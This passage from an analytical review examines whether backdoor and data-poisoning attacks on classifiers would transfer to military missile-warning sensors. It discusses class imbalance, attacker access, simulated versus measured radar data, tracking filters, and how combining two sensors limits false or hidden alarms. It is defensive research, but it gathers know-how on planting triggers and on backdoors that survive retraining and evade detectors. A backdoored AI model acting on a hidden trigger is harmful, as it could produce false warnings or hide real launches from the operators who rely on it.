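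The trigger may not explain all of this effect. A network trained mostly on one class tends to assign uncertain inputs to that class, so it would misclassify some rare digits this way even without a trigger. More worryingly, the activation clustering defence found 61.8% of the poisoned images when the common class was twice as large as the others, but only 31.5% when it was 100 times as large and 0.1% when it was 200 times as large.

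Pang, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* that uneven class sizes can also hinder an attacker. If the target class is rare, the altered examples outnumber the genuine ones. With 50 genuine examples and 250 altered ones, for instance, five-sixths of the class would be false, and the model could hardly learn what the class really looks like. Developers also tend to enlarge a small class with rotated, cropped or otherwise varied copies, and strong variation can stop a network from learning a trigger.

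These two papers are easier to reconcile because they concern errors in opposite directions. Lin and colleagues moved rare examples into a common class, which resembles hiding a rare event. The difficulty in Pang and colleagues' paper arises when common examples move into a rare class, which is more like inventing a rare event. Launches of new missile types would probably count as rare, but launches of common types might not.

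Poisoning a rare class in a small data set can make a model misclassify that class even without a trigger, in which case the attack is no longer a backdoor. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) studied a network that recognises vehicles by their sound. Trucks made up 2.7% of about 9,600 recordings, and cars 84.4%. After Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, the network classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. When Dahme added a trigger, the network misclassified 94.87% of trucks whether or not the trigger was present, so anyone who checked the accuracy for trucks alone would have noticed the problem.

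Dahme's figures do not fit together well. Dahme reports that the network trained on correct labels called almost no trucks cars. If that network recognised most trucks, misclassifying them after the attack should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points, but accuracy did not change. In another test, Dahme reports relabelling 192 trucks, although the training set had only about 182. The general warning is still sound, because if a class makes up a share $\beta$ of the test data and the other classes are unaffected, misclassifying all of it lowers overall accuracy by at most $\beta$. For a class with 1% of the data, that is one percentage point.

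### What access would an attacker need?

The published attacks require very different levels of access, and most simply assume the attacker has it. For forecasting models, Nguyen and colleagues contrast BackTime, in which the attacker alters the data set, with BadTime, in which the attacker controls the whole training process. They consider the second less practical. A government that collects its own data and trains its own models gives outsiders much less access than a company that downloads its data and models. Working in-house does not rule out a dishonest insider or supplier, but no attack experiment measures how likely either is.

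Some attacks do not require knowledge of the victim's network. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023) prepares its poisoned driving data with a different model from the victim's. But Dao and colleagues' clean-label attack on photographs had almost no effect when the network used to prepare the poison had a different design from the victim's.

Regular retraining could also gradually remove a backdoor from a warning model. When Souly and colleagues kept training backdoored language models on clean text, the backdoors slowly weakened, at rates that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. But the backdoors in downloaded fingerprinting encoders mostly survived retraining, so operators could not rely on retraining to remove them.

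### The gap between simulated and measured radar data

An attacker who cannot obtain real radar data can still simulate it. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, measured how much less effective attacks are when they rely on simulated data. They studied evasion attacks, not backdoors.

The researchers used SAMPLE, a dataset of 1,345 pairs of SAR images. Each pair shows one of ten military vehicles from the same angle in one measured and one simulated image. The researchers trained a stand-in network on the simulated images and used it to calculate a small misleading change to each one. They then added each change to the matching measured image and tested the altered images on eleven classifiers trained on measured data.

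The best of six attacks caused an error 79.5% of the time on average when the stand-in model was trained on measured images. When it was trained on simulated images instead, the best rate fell to 42.5%, and every attack lost between 40% and 52% of its success rate. Random noise of the same size caused errors less than 0.2% of the time, so the size of the perturbation alone does not explain the weakened attacks' errors.

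Peng and colleagues recovered part of the loss by adjusting the stand-in without using measured data. This raised the success rate of one standard attack from 25.0% to 47.4%, compared with 51.9% when the stand-in was trained on measured images.

The test favoured the attacker in some ways. Any wrong label counted as a success, and each simulated image had an exact measured partner. The researchers also trained the recognisers on all the available images, including the measured images that the attack altered, so it is hard to say how results on new images would differ.

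An evasion attack has to find a weakness that the stand-in and the real model share, but a simple dirty-label backdoor needs no stand-in because the real model learns the trigger from its own training data. Differences between simulated and real data matter for a backdoor if the model learns the trigger from simulated examples and later has to recognize it in real measurements. The LiDAR attack with the sign on a car worked despite those differences, but it did not have to deal with radar's phase effects.

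Clean-label attacks are more likely than dirty-label attacks to share the weakness that Peng and colleagues found, because many of them also use a stand-in network to calculate their alterations. For those attacks, the study is evidence against transfer to a model trained on secret data. For dirty-label attacks, it mainly shows that simulated and measured radar images differ enough to affect recognition, since the stand-in networks recognised over 99.9% of simulated images but only 46% to 66% of measured ones.

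### From the sensor to the classifier

The tests with the metal plate, the heated sign and the nodding or bending people show that a trigger can pass through a real sensor. All took place at short range, and none included software like that of a tracking radar.

Tracking software can weaken a trigger before the classifier receives it. With the weight $K = 0.3$ from the earlier tracking-filter example, a trigger that shifted one measurement by 10 kilometres would shift the filter's estimate by only 3 kilometres. Many trackers would discard the measurement because it fell too far from the predicted position. Researchers who edit finished recordings skip this stage, so their success rates do not account for these effects.

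Varying the data during training can also weaken an attack. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested two attacks that try to make a model misclassify one chosen image without a trigger. When the victim trained on randomly flipped and cropped images, success fell from 92% to 51% for one attack and from 88% to 19% for the other. They report that this standard practice greatly weakened the backdoor attacks too. An attacker can sometimes compensate by varying the trigger during training, as Li and colleagues did for photographs. The evidence so far suggests that varying the training data makes transfer less likely for triggers edited into the data, but it doesn't settle the question for physical triggers.

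### What a second sensor changes

Nearly all the published experiments stop at the model's output, but a warning system has further steps. In the US procedures Hayes describes, people review a report of a strategic attack after a second kind of sensor has checked it.

An invented example shows how much a backdoor attack's success depends on the rule for combining sensors. Sensor A has a backdoor that works 90% of the time, and for simplicity we assume the sensor answers correctly whenever the backdoor fails. Sensor B has no backdoor, gives a false alarm 1% of the time, and detects 95% of real launches. The two sensors' errors are independent.

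Suppose the backdoor makes A report a launch that has not happened. If the system issues a warning only when both sensors report a launch, the chance of a false warning is $0.9\times0.01$, or 0.9%. Now suppose the backdoor makes A miss a real launch. If either sensor's report is enough, the system misses the launch only when both sensors do, a chance of $0.9\times0.05$, or 4.5%. If both must report, the chance of detecting the launch is $0.1\times0.95$, or 9.5%, so the system misses it 90.5% of the time.

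| Situation | Both must report | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| False warning, A's backdoor triggered | 0.9% | 90.1% |
| False warning, both sensors clean | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Missed launch, A's backdoor triggered | 90.5% | 4.5% |
| Missed launch, both sensors clean | 9.75% | 0.25% |

In the rows for clean sensors, A has the same error rates as B. Requiring both sensors to report a launch protects well against a backdoor that causes false alarms, but very badly against one that hides real launches. Accepting a report from either sensor has the opposite effect. No rule for combining two yes-or-no answers protects against both backdoors, although people or a third sensor could help to settle a disagreement. When A falsely reports a launch, B disagrees 99% of the time, and an operator who investigates the disagreement might find the backdoor.

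This protection depends on B being clean. If both models learned from the same poisoned data, the same trigger might affect both. Let $q$ be the chance that B also gives a false report when A's backdoor has worked. The chance of a joint false report is then

$$0.9\times q$$

With a clean B, $q$ is 1% and the result is 0.9%. If B has its own backdoor that works 90% of the time, independently of A's, the result is 81%. If the two backdoors always succeed or fail together, the result is 90% and the second sensor adds no protection. By the same reasoning, when the attacker hides a launch and either sensor's report is enough to detect it, the chance of a miss rises from 4.5% with a clean B to between 81% and 90% with a backdoored B.

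Sharing data does not guarantee this outcome, because the trigger also has to reach both sensors. If the trigger reached B only half the time, $q$ would be about 45% and the chance of a joint false report about 41%. One trigger is less likely to affect both an infrared sensor and a radar than to affect two radars. But two models with separate inputs could still share labels or simulated events, which would make checking one against the other less independent than it looks.

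The closest published result is from the LiDAR study, where the attack worked at least as well against a detector that also used a camera as against those that used LiDAR alone. The combined detector was a single model that took both inputs, so the result is little evidence of how an attack would work against two separately trained models whose answers have to agree.

### Arguments for and against transfer

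One reason to expect the results to transfer is that training rewards any pattern that predicts the labels, including a backdoor trigger, whether the data come from a camera, a radio or a heart monitor. Researchers have planted backdoors in models for all three, and in models for radar, LiDAR and thermal images. Xu and colleagues describe others in models that classify land use and road quality from overhead images. It would be surprising if models trained on tracks or infrared plumes were an exception. Secrecy also keeps independent researchers from checking these models for backdoors, and the available backdoor detectors are unreliable even on familiar data.

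States also have an evident motive. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, an article on a West Point website, argues that the United States should secretly poison the data that its adversaries' military AI relies on. A government considering such attacks has reason to expect that other governments are considering them too.

The published successes show what happens after an attacker gains access, not how often an attacker could gain it. Researchers choose the data set, the trigger and usually the victim's network, and failed attacks are much harder to publish than successful ones. One would therefore expect many published successes even if most attacks failed under less convenient conditions. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much less often after changes to only one or two details. The article on covert poisoning is an argument for a policy,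 not evidence that any state has carried it out.

Skeptics can make a strong case that the published results transfer poorly, because a real attack has to succeed at many steps. An attacker has to reach the training data, alter enough of it without being discovered, and make the trigger survive the sensor and the tracking software. The backdoor then has to survive any retraining, and a second sensor and several people have to accept the result. Even if each of these five steps had a 50% chance of success, all five would succeed only about 3% of the time. No published experiment covers the whole sequence.

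That calculation treats the steps as independent, and they probably aren't. An organisation with enough knowledge and access to manage the first step is more likely than others to manage the rest. Attackers can also adapt their methods, whereas the benchmark tested older ones that nobody had tuned to the new conditions. A backdoor could also do harm without completing the sequence. Operators who discovered one during a crisis might stop trusting a sensor they needed, even if it had never produced a warning that anybody believed.
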